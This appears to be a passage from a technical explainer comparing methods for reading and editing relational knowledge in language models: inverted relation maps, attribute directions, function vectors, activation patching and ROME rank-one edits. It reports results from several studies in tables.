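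The problem can be even worse when the answers are numbers. In Rohweder and colleagues' first run on OLMo-3-7B, the maps for presidents' birth years and election years were 100 per cent faithful, but only because the tokenizer had separated the space before a year from its digits, and both the model and the map predicted the space. When the researchers moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 74 per cent for birth years and 79 per cent for election years. Hernandez and colleagues left both relations out of their LLaMA-13B results because its tokenizer splits years into digits, and nearly every year begins with 1.

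### The past tense of "close"

Most of the edited texts that Hernandez and colleagues print are internally consistent. After an edit from "Apple" to "Google", GPT-J continues "Siri was created by" with "Google" and then mentions Google Maps. After an edit that changes Chris Martin's band from "Coldplay" to "Foo Fighters", it adds that the band is among the most popular rock bands in the world.

In one example, the researchers asked for the past tense of "close" and edited the subject state to change the answer from "closed" to "walked". GPT-J output "walked" and then generated a question asking for the past tense of "read". This counts as a success under the top-1 criterion and contributes to the 97 per cent edit success for past tenses.

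A verb whose past tense is "walked" is more or less the verb "walk", so it is hard to say what new fact about "close" the edit could have installed. Miles Davis, by contrast, could have played the guitar and still been Miles Davis. The most likely interpretation is that the edit made the subject state resemble "walk", and the model then applied the past-tense relation correctly to the wrong verb. But the edit may just have pushed the model towards the word "walked", and the top-1 score would be the same in either case.

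The same doubt applies to any relation in which each object belongs to a single subject. If an edit makes the model name Tokyo as the capital of France, it may have changed only that attribute of France, or it may have turned the state for France into something close to the state for Japan. Some of the highest scores in the table are for such relations, so a high success rate is weak evidence that an edit changes only one attribute of the subject. Musicians' instruments are a better test of this because many musicians play each one.

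### Reusable directions for attributes

An inverted-map edit requires a new calculation for each pair of outputs. Chanin and colleagues calculate an attribute direction, such as the one for "located in France", once and can then use it for any city.

They estimate W and b for the relation "located in the country" and apply the low-rank pseudo-inverse W† to the object's state:

v = average of W†(o − b), scaled to length 1

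Here o is the model's state for "France" in one prompt, and the average is over the training prompts whose answer is France. The formula must subtract b because it starts from only one object's state.

Their o differs from the output state in Hernandez and colleagues' method in two ways. It averages over all the tokens of the object's name, so names with the same first token no longer look alike. It also comes from layer 21 in Llama-2-7B and layer 20 in GPT-J rather than from the last layer. The corresponding subject states come from layers 17 and 14.

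The directions can classify as well as edit. To guess which country a city is in, one takes the dot product of its subject state with the direction for every country and picks the largest. To move Paris from France to Germany, one subtracts the direction for France and adds the direction for Germany, at the last subject token and after every layer:

Δsˡ = α‖sˡ‖(v_new − v_old)

‖sˡ‖ is the length of the subject state after layer l, so the step grows with the state. The researchers tried values of α from 0 to 1 and chose 0.075 for Llama-2-7B and 0.05 for GPT-J. Each step is then at most 15 per cent of the state's length in Llama-2-7B and 10 per cent in GPT-J. But each edit carries forward to later layers, so many small steps can add up to a large change.

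Chanin and colleagues used the same dataset but removed relations in which every subject has its own object, such as countries and their capitals, which left 39 relations. A direction for "has Paris as its capital" could be trained on only one country, with none left for testing. They split each relation's facts in half for training and testing, dropped the facts that the model got wrong, and repeated the experiment with five random splits.

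Each test subject was assigned a new object at random. An edit succeeded if it made the new object more probable than the old one. A name of several tokens was scored by the lowest probability among its tokens, so that longer names were not at a disadvantage.

They compared attribute directions with two simpler ways of finding a vector. The first trains a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that finds the boundary best separating, say, cities in France from other cities, and uses the direction perpendicular to that boundary as the vector. The second averages the states of the cities in France. The table gives the mean scores over relations, in per cent.

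| Source of the direction | Llama-2-7B, classification | Llama-2-7B, edit success | GPT-J, classification | GPT-J, edit success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute direction | 81 | 78 | 81 | 84 |
| Attribute direction from the first object token and last layer | 74 | 78 | 78 | 86 |
| SVM | 73 | 69 | 75 | 76 |
| Averaged states | 70 | 55 | 73 | 56 |

Attribute directions beat the SVM at editing in all five splits on both models, by a margin too large to be chance. Their advantage at classification was less consistent. In GPT-J, the SVM did better in two of the five splits when every test fact counted equally.

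Using all the object's tokens and an earlier layer clearly helped classification but did not improve editing. The version closest to Hernandez and colleagues' original map had the same edit success in Llama-2-7B and slightly higher success in GPT-J. Most of the editing advantage over the SVM therefore seems to come from inverting the map rather than from these two changes.

The averaged states recognize an attribute nearly as well as the SVM but are much worse at changing it. A direction can reliably indicate an attribute without having much effect on the answer, which is a common objection to using trained classifiers as evidence about a model. Step length could also have contributed to the gap. The average states for France and Germany have much in common because both represent cities, so the difference vector between them may be short, which would make the edit weaker at the same α.

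Giving every relation equal weight raises the scores, as in the first experiment. When Chanin and colleagues pooled the individual facts instead, attribute directions changed the answer in 70 to 74 per cent of cases in GPT-J, depending on the split, and 72 to 76 per cent in Llama-2-7B. With the SVM, the figures were 55 to 60 per cent in GPT-J and 61 to 65 per cent in Llama-2-7B.

### Rank, examples and layers

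Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the inverse needs to be low-rank. Performance in Llama-2-7B peaked when they kept about 200 of the 4,096 singular values, and it was much worse with a full inverse. For the main results on both models, they used 192, which is within the range that Hernandez and colleagues selected for individual relations in GPT-J.

Unexpectedly, estimating the map from an example with a different object gave better directions. This was tested in Llama-2-7B with a single training example per map. When the example had the same object as the direction, such as a city in France for "located in France", edit success and classification accuracy were both 31 per cent. When it had a different object, such as China, edit success was 70 per cent and accuracy was 69 per cent.

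The researchers could not explain this and suspected that examples with other objects prevent the direction from fitting one case too closely. The formula offers a more specific explanation. With one example, whose subject state is s₁ and whose object state is o₁, the bias is b = o₁ − Ws₁. Substituting this into the formula for the direction gives

W†(o − b) = W†(o − o₁) + W†Ws₁

If both o and o₁ are states for "France", the first term is close to zero, which leaves a filtered copy of one French city's state, including features unrelated to France. If o₁ is a state for "China", the first term contains the difference between the two countries, which is required for the edit. Because W underestimates how much the output changes, its inverse should also make this difference larger relative to the features of the individual city.

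Rohweder and colleagues observed a similar cancellation when they tried to read attributes without editing them. Their method subtracted the states of eight reference people from the state of a French speaker. The word "French" had a median rank of 47 in the vocabulary with non-French references, but fell to 665 with French ones. A version of the method without the subtraction did not have this problem.

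The choice of layer for building the direction also involves a tradeoff between edit success and classification accuracy. Chanin and colleagues built directions from subject layers 10 to 21 of Llama-2-7B. Edit success was highest for the earliest of these layers, while classification accuracy rose until layer 19. GPT-J showed the same pattern. The rise in accuracy is consistent with the subject state gradually gaining information across layers.

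In this experiment, the researchers edited the "Davis" state at every layer, regardless of which layer the direction came from, so leakage from an unedited "Davis" state cannot explain the decline in edit success. Perhaps a direction from a late layer is a poor match for the early layers, where a change can still affect the answer. The researchers did not edit earlier tokens of the subject, such as "Miles", so some leakage may persist at every setting.

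### Why the two averages are not comparable

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that the methods are about equally good, even though GPT-J scored 81 per cent in the first and 84 per cent in the second. The differences do not all favour the same method.

The test of attribute directions is easier than the test of inverted-map edits in several ways. It measures relative probability instead of top-1 success, applies the edit at every layer, and excludes some relations from the dataset. It is harder in other ways. Chanin and colleagues used one layer, one rank and one α for all relations in a model, while Hernandez and colleagues tuned the layer and rank for each relation. The directions from Chanin and colleagues also had to work for subjects that weren't used to build them, whereas an inverted-map edit uses the actual outputs for the subject and its chosen counterpart. A fair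 comparison would run both edits on the same facts and score them by both criteria.

Even the first experiment's criterion is somewhat uncertain. Merullo and colleagues repeated the method in 2025 and reported top-1 success separately as "hard causality", which they describe as a variant of the original measure. They may have used a looser criterion for their ordinary scores, or the original code may have differed from its published description.

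### Newer models

Merullo and colleagues did the main repetition of inverted-map edits on other models. They tested OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, open models from 2024 whose training data is public, and retested GPT-J. They used the factual relations from the original dataset to find out whether edit success depends on how often a subject and its object appear together in the training text.

In the OLMo models, edit success for a relation had a correlation of 0.82 with how often, on average, its subjects and objects appeared together in the training data. Average edit success exceeded 90 per cent for relations whose subjects and objects appeared together at least about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B's training data, 2,000 times in GPT-J's and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B's. Snapshots from early in training fitted the same pattern, so edits could already succeed for relations with enough co-occurrences. However,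 the researchers did not retrain models with different data, and they do not claim that frequency is the cause.

Constellations were again an outlier. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars with five worked examples in the prompt, but edits succeeded only 44 per cent of the time. So a model can answer questions about a relation well even when edits to that relation often fail. A star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. Among the five relations that Merullo and colleagues highlight, the order from best to worst was largest cities, currencies, company headquarters, chief executives and constellations. GPT-J's scores in the original experiment followed the same order.

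Frequency may also explain why well-known examples make the method look more reliable than it is. When Rohweder and colleagues tested their map for capitals on OLMo-3-7B, it predicted 7 of 9 correctly for countries in the original dataset, but only 5 of 13 for countries they had added, which appear less often in text. They did not test edits with inverted maps, but the 99 per cent edit success for GPT-J's capitals comes from the same small original dataset and might not hold for a longer list of countries.

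A brief search in October 2026 found no test of inverted-map edits or attribute directions on a model released in 2025 or 2026. For OLMo-3-7B, released in 2025, Rohweder and colleagues report faithfulness of 88 per cent for capitals, 7 per cent for fathers and 5 per cent for chief executives. These scores are almost the same as GPT-J's, although the score for instruments rose from 59 to 89 per cent under their different tuning. The relations that were hardest for GPT-J still lack faithful maps in this newer model, and they would probably be hard to edit there too, since faithfulness correlates with edit success.

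## Adding a relation vector to change which relation the model applies

An inverted-map edit changes which instrument the model associates with Miles Davis. Adding a relation vector leaves that association unchanged but makes the model output a different fact about him, such as his birthplace, when prompted for his instrument. Researchers add the vector at the last token of the prompt, where the model combines the relation with the entity to predict the next word, rather than at the last token of the subject.

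In 2023, two groups extracted relation vectors from different parts of the network. The vector that Merullo and colleagues extracted from an MLP late in the model seems to convert the name of a country directly into the name of its capital. The vector in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) came from attention heads in earlier layers and seems to make later layers do the conversion.

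### From "China" to "Beijing"

In Merullo and colleagues' prompt about capitals, the MLP of layer 19 turned "Poland" into "Warsaw". They saved the vector that this MLP added to the final token's state. If the vector represents "capital of" and nothing specific to Poland, adding it should also turn other countries into their capitals.

The researchers tested this on texts in which GPT-2 Medium was about to produce a country's name but nothing suggested capitals. Each text repeated three random words and a country, as in "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", a pattern that makes the model predict "China". They then replaced the MLP outputs in the last six of the model's 24 layers (18 to 23, counting from 0) with copies of the saved vector. They ran the same test with vectors for capitalizing a word and for the past tense. Each vector came from a single ordinary prompt.

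| Relation | Correct word ranked first | Average rank without the vector | Average rank with it | No real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital city | 21.3% | about 10 | about 3 | about 37% |
| Lower case to upper case | 53.5% | about 5 | not reported | about 4% |
| Verb to past tense | 7.8% | about 7 | about 3 | about 19% |

The ranks come from averages of reciprocal ranks (1 for first place, ½ for second, and so on), so a few very low ranks hardly affect them. The vectors moved the right word up in most runs, but often not to the top. When the capital-city vector had no effect, the country usually stayed in first place. Occasionally the wrong city came first, such as Vienna for Armenia. The researchers suspect that the model had never learned some of the less common capitals. The vector worked more often on US states. It had no effect in about 20 per cent of those runs, and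 the average rank of the state capitals rose from about 17th to 4th.

Tokenization caused other failures. The uppercasing vector worked less well on words that are a single token in lowercase but split when capitalized, such as "purple", which becomes "Pur" and "ple".

Using the vector in any single late layer raised the right word by a similar amount but did not make it the top prediction. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model normally makes several similar updates in a row. The repeated copies also erase everything else the six MLPs would have written. Because the researchers compared the result with an ordinary run, the test does not show how much of the change comes from this loss.

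A separate experiment on object colours did make that comparison. The correct answer was the capitalized colour, and the intact model gave it 41 per cent of the time. Removing roughly the top third of the MLPs reduced this to 4.5 per cent, and replacing them with the uppercasing vector raised it to 29.5 per cent.

Subtracting the uppercasing vector instead reduced accuracy to zero. On prompts that called for a lower-case answer, subtracting the vector reduced accuracy less than adding it did. Merullo and colleagues conclude that subtraction turns capitals into lower-case letters. Adding and subtracting the vector clearly have different effects, but an increase in correct lower-case answers would have been stronger evidence that subtraction reverses uppercasing.

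The capital-city vector also helped when the prompt itself asked for a capital. Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-2 Medium gave the expected answer 5.6 per cent of the time. When asked for Poland's capital, for instance, it began a full sentence instead of naming the city. The vector raised this score to 33.0 per cent. Some of the gain must come from a change in the form of the answer, since the prompt had already specified the relation.

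### Which relations and models it works for

The results were weaker on GPT-J. Uppercasing worked well, but the effect on the past tense was smaller and the effect on capitals was very slight. The researchers had to find suitable layers for GPT-2 Medium by hand, so they may have missed the best settings for the larger model.

They also argue that the mechanism applies only to one-to-one relations, in which each object belongs to one subject. They used the logit lens to look for the pattern seen with Poland, in which the subject's name becomes the top prediction before the answer replaces it. The pattern was absent for people's nationalities, countries' languages and animals' categories, where several subjects can share an object. It appeared only some of the time for plurals, even though they are one-to-one. This evidence comes from observing how the model processes these relations, not from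 failed interventions, but it fits the fact that adding an offset preserves the differences between subjects. A vector of this kind would therefore probably not produce Miles Davis's instrument from his name.

The pattern also disappears when the prompt already contains the answer. If the prompt states that Poland's capital is Warsaw, the logit lens gives "Warsaw" by layer 16, without first giving "Poland". The model can then copy the answer through attention, with little need for the late MLPs.

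### How attention heads provide a function vector

Todd and colleagues call their relation vectors function vectors. They began with few-shot prompts, such as ten pairs of antonyms followed by a new word. These prompts don't name the relation, so the model has to infer it from the examples. In GPT-J, the researchers averaged the last token's state after layer 12 over many antonym prompts. When they added this average to the state for a prompt with no examples, the model gave the right antonym 24.3 per cent of the time.

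The researchers got better results by selecting individual attention heads. An attention sublayer contains several heads, each of which reads from earlier tokens and adds a vector to the state. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, or 448 altogether. For each head h and relation r, the researchers computed āₕʳ, the head's average output at the last token over 100 prompts with correct examples.

They then shuffled the answers within the examples, so that "hot" might come with "small", and the prompt no longer showed a consistent relation. Into a run on this shuffled prompt p̃, they inserted the average output of one head at a time and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer y:

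effect of h = P(y | p̃, with h's output set to āₕʳ) − P(y | p̃)

Averaging over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks gives the head's average indirect effect. The researchers kept the 10 heads with the largest effects in GPT-J, and up to 100 in larger models. The selected heads are the same for every relation, and mostly attend to the answers in the examples. Only their average outputs differ between relations, and the function vector is the sum of those outputs:

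vʳ = Σₕ āₕʳ

The researchers added vʳ to the last token's state about a third of the way through the network (layer 9 in GPT-J). The table shows how often the model then ranked the first token of the correct answer highest, averaged over six relations: antonyms, capitalization, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses, and plurals.

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
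|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These scores cover only words that the model gets right with ten correct examples, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. In the same test on GPT-J, the plain average of states reached 79.5 per cent with shuffled examples but only 9.5 per cent without examples. Function vectors also worked on 34 other tasks, averaging 80.4 per cent with shuffled examples and 46.1 per cent without examples in GPT-J.

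Scores are higher with shuffled examples partly because such prompts still show the layout and the kind of word required. In both settings, the vector provides a relation that the prompt lacks, but one of Todd and colleagues' tests on natural sentences comes close to replacing a relation that the prompt requests. They gave GPT-J a sentence ending in "can be understood as a synonym for" and added the antonym vector. The correct antonym appeared within five tokens in 52.7 per cent of cases, compared with 2.4 per cent without the vector.

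Function vectors can also be combined. For a list of countries, we can take the vector for copying the last item, add the vector for naming the first item's capital, and subtract the vector for copying the first item. The result should make GPT-J name the last country's capital. This combined vector succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a function vector extracted directly for the task and 32 per cent for ten worked examples. The same calculation for translating the last word into French succeeded only 6 per cent of the time.

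### Carrying out a relation or triggering it

A vector could change "Poland" to "Warsaw" either by being the difference between the two words or by causing later layers to look up a capital. Merullo and colleagues' vector seems to be the difference itself, since it works in the last layers, where little computation remains. Todd and colleagues argue that function vectors instead cause later layers to do the lookup.

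Antonyms provide a simple argument. Suppose a fixed offset v turned every word into its opposite:

big + v = small

small + v = big

A single function vector v makes GPT-J produce antonyms in both directions. If the model only added v to the word, then word + v = antonym and antonym + v = word. Adding these equations gives 2v = 0, so v would be zero and have no effect. The layers after the insertion point must therefore do something with v other than add it to the word.

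Function vectors are effective in early and middle layers, but their effect falls to almost nothing in late ones. An offset between words should still work in late layers, because the running sum would carry it to the output. Hidden states also grow longer with depth, which could weaken the effect of a fixed-length vector, but this is probably not the main reason for the decline. When Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) scaled the vector to the length of the state in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, the gains were still concentrated in the middle layers.

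Todd and colleagues also tested whether function vectors merely make suitable answers more likely. The decoder head's top words for the capital cities vector are "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". They therefore built new vectors that the decoder head turns into almost the same word probabilities, matching either the top 100 words or the whole vocabulary. They used these in place of the function vector in GPT-J, without examples in the prompt.

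| Relation | Function vector | Match for the top 100 words | Match for all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalization | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital city | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

Matching the top 100 words reproduced little of the effect, except for capitals and, to some extent, plurals. For most of these relations, the effect therefore depends on more than a boost to likely answers. The results for the whole vocabulary are harder to interpret, because about 50,000 probabilities are in principle enough to determine nearly everything about a vector with 4,096 coordinates except its length. A good match may therefore have recovered most of the original function vector, which could explain why the match for French works almost as well as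 the original.

The two kinds of relation vector may belong to successive stages of one process, in which attention heads supply the relation and late MLPs then apply it. Neither group tested whether adding a function vector causes the late MLPs to output the vector that Merullo and colleagues found.

### When the relation and the entity take effect

The best test of whether one relation can replace another is to move the whole state at the last token from one prompt to another. Suppose the first prompt is about Carol Jantsch's instrument and the second is about Miles Davis's birthplace. If the state from the Jantsch prompt contains only the relation, the model should answer "trumpet" when that state is inserted into the Davis prompt. If the state also contains the entity, the model should answer "tuba".

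Wang, Whyte and Xu tried this with ten relations in a 32-layer model in *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024). They replaced the last token's states from the first layer up to a chosen end layer. For instruments, when the end layer was between 9 and 17, the model gave the receiving subject's own instrument 87.5 per cent of the time and the other person's 4.8 per cent. With later end layers, the figures were 5.6 and 93.3 per cent. All ten relations behaved similarly. The relation between musicians and instruments is not one-to-one, so the restriction that Merullo and colleagues describe does not apply to middle-layer states.

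Wang and colleagues also inserted the relation states into prompts that contained only a subject. For most relations, accuracy was close to that with a full prompt in both Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The exceptions included chief executives and constellations, two of the hardest relations to edit with inverted maps.

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, measured the timing in more detail and also tested steering, which adds a direction to the state instead of replacing it. The experiments covered four open models and eight kinds of short prompt about capitals, official languages, chemical symbols and various word forms. In the patching experiments, Agarwal moved the last token's state between prompts at every other layer. In a prompt about France's capital, a state from a prompt about France's language should change the answer from "Paris" to "French", and a state from a prompt about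 Japan's capital should change it to "Tokyo".

The change to "French" could also result from copying that word. Agarwal therefore moved the state from a prompt about Japan's language into the prompt about France's capital. At the best middle layer of each model, 79 to 86 per cent of patches of this kind made the model apply the new relation to the original entity ("French"), and at most 11 per cent made it copy the other prompt's answer ("Japanese").

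For steering, Agarwal calculated relation directions by averaging the differences between prompts about the same entity but different relations. An entity direction was the difference between a single pair of prompts with the same relation but different entities. In the table, a change "takes hold" at the first tested layer where patching succeeds more than 40 per cent of the time both there and at the next tested layer. The other columns show how often steering produced the intended answer.

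| Model (layers) | Relation takes hold | Entity takes hold | Relation direction, middle / late | Entity direction, middle / late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B (28) | layer 6 | layer 18 | 63% / 61% | 7% / 87% |
| Llama-3-8B (32) | layer 10 | layer 20 | 77% / 59% | 16% / 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (36) | layer 16 | layer 32 | 62% / 41% | 1% / 43% |
| Phi-2 (32) | layer 14 | layer 24 | 68% / 76% | 25% / 86% |

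Random directions succeeded at most 1.5 per cent of the time, so the scores do not come from just any disturbance to the state. The exact layers depend on the choice of a 40 per cent threshold. Raising it to 50 per cent shrinks the gap in Llama-3.2-3B from 12 layers to 4, but the relation came first in every model at all four thresholds Agarwal tried.

The entity scores are a less independent check than they may appear, because adding the unscaled difference between Japan's state and France's to France's state gives exactly Japan's state. This is the same as patching in Japan's state. The relation directions, however, are averages over many prompts, so their success shows that one vector can change the relation for different entities.

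Relation directions also remain fairly effective in late layers, where function vectors fail. The two results may be compatible because a function vector comes from earlier attention heads, whereas a direction calculated from late-layer states may already contain the offset from the entity to its answer, much like Merullo and colleagues' vector. Agarwal did not test this explanation.

The model has information about the entity before that information reaches the last token. Replacing the state at the entity's own token succeeded 90 to 100 per cent of the time in early and middle layers, but only 2 to 4 per cent in late layers, where replacing the last token's state succeeded 88 to 97 per cent of the time. This is direct evidence that the model has moved the information by the late layers, and it helps explain why late edits to the subject state fail.

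### Changing the format or language of the prompt

A relation vector that represents only a relation should not depend on the wording of the prompts it came from. Todd and colleagues' function vectors pass a mild version of this test. Across 20 other layouts for the question and answer, GPT-J, given no examples, scored an average of 40.0 per cent with the vector and 6.2 per cent without it, though scores varied considerably between layouts.

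Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city" instead of from examples. In the best models, adding these vectors raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20 per cent to above 50. But the 20 most influential heads for instructions and the 20 for examples had only 7 in common in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Adding both the instruction vector and the example vector usually worked better than adding one. In some models, adding one vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit comes from making a larger change to the model's activations.

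More seriously, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that function vectors can depend more on a prompt's format than on its relation. They extracted vectors for seven relations from English examples, French or Spanish examples, and multiple-choice questions, using Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters. For the same relation, the vectors from ordinary examples and from multiple-choice questions were nearly at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 across relations, where 1 means identical directions. The vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice answers were words instead of letters.

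The difference also affected steering. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts with three antonym pairs followed by two English words and their French translations, then tried to steer it back to antonyms. Without steering, the model favoured the French translation of "salty". A function vector from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector from French examples instead favoured the beginnings of French antonyms, and one from multiple-choice questions raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. These results come from a single printed example, and the researchers multiplied the vector by 10, which may have exaggerated the side effects. The same tendencies appeared across relations in the larger models they tested.

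Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads that gave similar outputs for the same relation in any format. They call the sum of these outputs a concept vector. Concept vectors from all three formats favoured "sweet", by 35 to 54 points. They had almost no effect on prompts without examples, so they can strengthen a relation already in the prompt but cannot introduce one. In all four models, none of the five best heads for concept vectors were among the five best for function vectors.

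However, function vectors are not entirely tied to their format. When the researchers inserted average head outputs from multiple-choice questions into English prompts with shuffled examples, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. In the opposite direction, the increase was only 0.02. An earlier paper, *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025), found no linear representation of "previous" and "next" that stayed the same across formats.

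Changing the language gives more encouraging results, though partly because the vectors are imprecise. Laiyk and colleagues extracted translation vectors from English–French, English–German and English–Spanish word pairs in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. Each vector also raised the rank of correct translations in other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. In Gemma-2-2B, the Italian, Spanish and Russian translations of "password" all became more probable. Six to eight of the ten most influential heads were the same across language pairs. The vector thus represents something closer to "translate" than "translate into French", which is a drawback if one wants a particular language. The researchers measured changes in rank, and a correct word can rise thousands of places without becoming the model's answer.

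*Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that vectors from one language improved emotion classification in other languages without examples in those languages. The vectors reproduced only part of the effect of ordinary few-shot prompting.

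## Comparison with rank-one weight editing and prompting

ROME stores a new fact permanently in a model's weights, but it changes the subject state in much the same way as an inverted-map edit. Prompting needs no access to the network's internals. Several studies compare some of these methods, but no known study tests all three on the same facts.

### How ROME stores a fact

ROME changes the second of the two matrices in an MLP, called M here to distinguish it from the W of a relation map. At the token "Davis", the MLP's first matrix and its nonlinear function produce a vector k, and the MLP outputs Mk. Meng and colleagues treat M as a memory, in which k is a key that identifies the subject and Mk is the value that M returns for it. To make the model describe Miles Davis as a guitarist, they choose a layer, find his key, find a value that leads to "guitar", and change M so that it returns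 this value for his key.

The researchers chose the layer using a noise experiment on GPT-2 XL, which they call causal tracing. Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 of the 18.6 percentage points lost to the noise, while restoring attention outputs there recovered 1.6 points. When they froze the MLPs at this token in their noisy state, restoring the hidden state in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring it in higher layers still did. The MLPs in between therefore seem to add information that the answer depends on.

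This step doesn't have to be repeated for every fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives layer 6 as ROME's default for GPT-J, based on averaged tracing results, and *CounterMoral* (2026) skips tracing and uses a software toolkit's default layer. (Whether tracing finds the best layer for editing is a separate question.)

The key varies slightly with the words before the subject. Meng and colleagues therefore compute k* by averaging the subject's key over 50 random openings of 2 to 10 tokens, each generated by the model and followed by the subject's name.

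To find the value, they use gradient descent. They replace the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector z and adjust z to minimize

−log P("guitar" | "Miles Davis plays the") + D

where D measures how far z changes the model's predictions after "Miles Davis is a". The first term makes the new answer more probable. The second discourages vectors that would turn Davis into something other than a musician. The result is v*, and the weights have not changed yet.

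The last step is a least-squares problem. Let the columns of K be the keys that M already handles, and the columns of V the matching values. ROME looks for a matrix M′ that fits the old pairs as well as possible and the new pair exactly:

minimize ‖M′K − V‖, subject to M′k* = v*

If M is already the best fit to the old pairs, then MKKᵀ = VKᵀ. The problem with the added constraint has a similar solution, except for one more term with an unknown column vector Λ:

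M′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V, so the researchers never need to know the old values. Writing C for KKᵀ gives

M′ = M + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Substituting this into M′k* = v* gives the missing vector:

Λ = (v* − Mk*) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The change to M is called "rank-one" because it is a column vector times a row vector. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text and reuse it for every edit. The derivation assumes that M is a least-squares solution, which ordinary training does not guarantee, so evidence that the formula works in practice has to come from experiments.

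### An activation edit with a switch

The formula also gives the edit's effect on every other token. Multiplying M′ by an arbitrary key k gives

M′k = Mk + g(k)(v* − Mk*), where g(k) = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / k*ᵀC⁻¹k*

For the edited subject, k equals k* and g is 1, so the MLP's output changes by v* − Mk*. The layer adds this output to the running sum, so the subject state changes by the same vector. Adding v* − Mk* directly to the Miles Davis state after that layer would have the same effect on this token. ROME is thus equivalent to an activation edit that the subject's key switches on and that remains in the weights.

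For other subjects, g depends on how closely their keys resemble k*. The matrix C⁻¹ reduces the weight of features that most keys have in common. Suppose keys have only two coordinates, and half of all subjects have the key (10, 1) and half have (10, −1). C is then proportional to the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. The table shows what share of the edit each key would receive if the edited subject had the key (10, 1).

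| Key | Share with C⁻¹ | Share without C⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1), the edited subject | 1 | 1 |
| (10, 0), a subject in between | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| (10, −1), a subject of the other kind | 0 | 0.98 |

Without C⁻¹, the large first coordinate would make every subject's key look similar to Miles Davis's, and the edit would make the model describe them all as guitarists. When C⁻¹ is included, the edit has no effect on the dissimilar subject but still has half its effect on the one in between. The most demanding test of specificity therefore uses neighbouring subjects, whose keys may resemble the edited subject's.

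The key also makes the edit one-directional. Meng and colleagues note that changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change its answer when a prompt names Seattle and asks for the city's landmark. The text before the answer contains no token with the Space Needle's key, so the edit has no effect.

ROME and inverted-map edits both change the representation of the last subject token, and ROME's default layer in GPT-J lies within the range that worked best for inverted-map edits. ROME searches for a vector that produces the desired answer, while an inverted-map edit calculates one from a linear formula without checking whether it works. A successful ROME edit shows that some change at this position can produce the new object. An inverted-map edit succeeds only if the formula predicts such a change, so its success rate can reveal more about the relation map even when it is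 lower than ROME's.

Later evidence fits this description of ROME. In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) split the log-probability of an answer into contributions from each attention and MLP sublayer, before and after successful edits. Although ROME edits an MLP, most of the support for the new object in GPT-2 XL came from attention in the middle and late layers, as one would expect if attention copies the altered information from the subject's position to the end of the prompt. They found the same pattern for ordinary fine-tuning and for edits made through the prompt. However, they did not test whether removing those attention outputs would undo the edit.

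Rank-one editing doesn't require a transformer, since it needs only a matrix that maps keys to values. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same steps to Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. Because the update has a simple form, it also leaves a recognizable trace. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), its rank-one structure can help identify the edited layer, and the altered matrix can help identify the relation. Anyone who has kept the update can also undo the edit by subtracting it.

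### ROME's scores on CounterFact

In 2022, Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 CounterFact statements with GPT-2 XL and 2,000 with GPT-J. Both models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In the table, constrained fine-tuning limits the size of each weight change, and MEND trains a second network to predict the change. The last column shows specificity on neighbouring subjects, and all figures are percentages.

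| Model and method | New object beats old | Same, after rewording | Neighbours keep old object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
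| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

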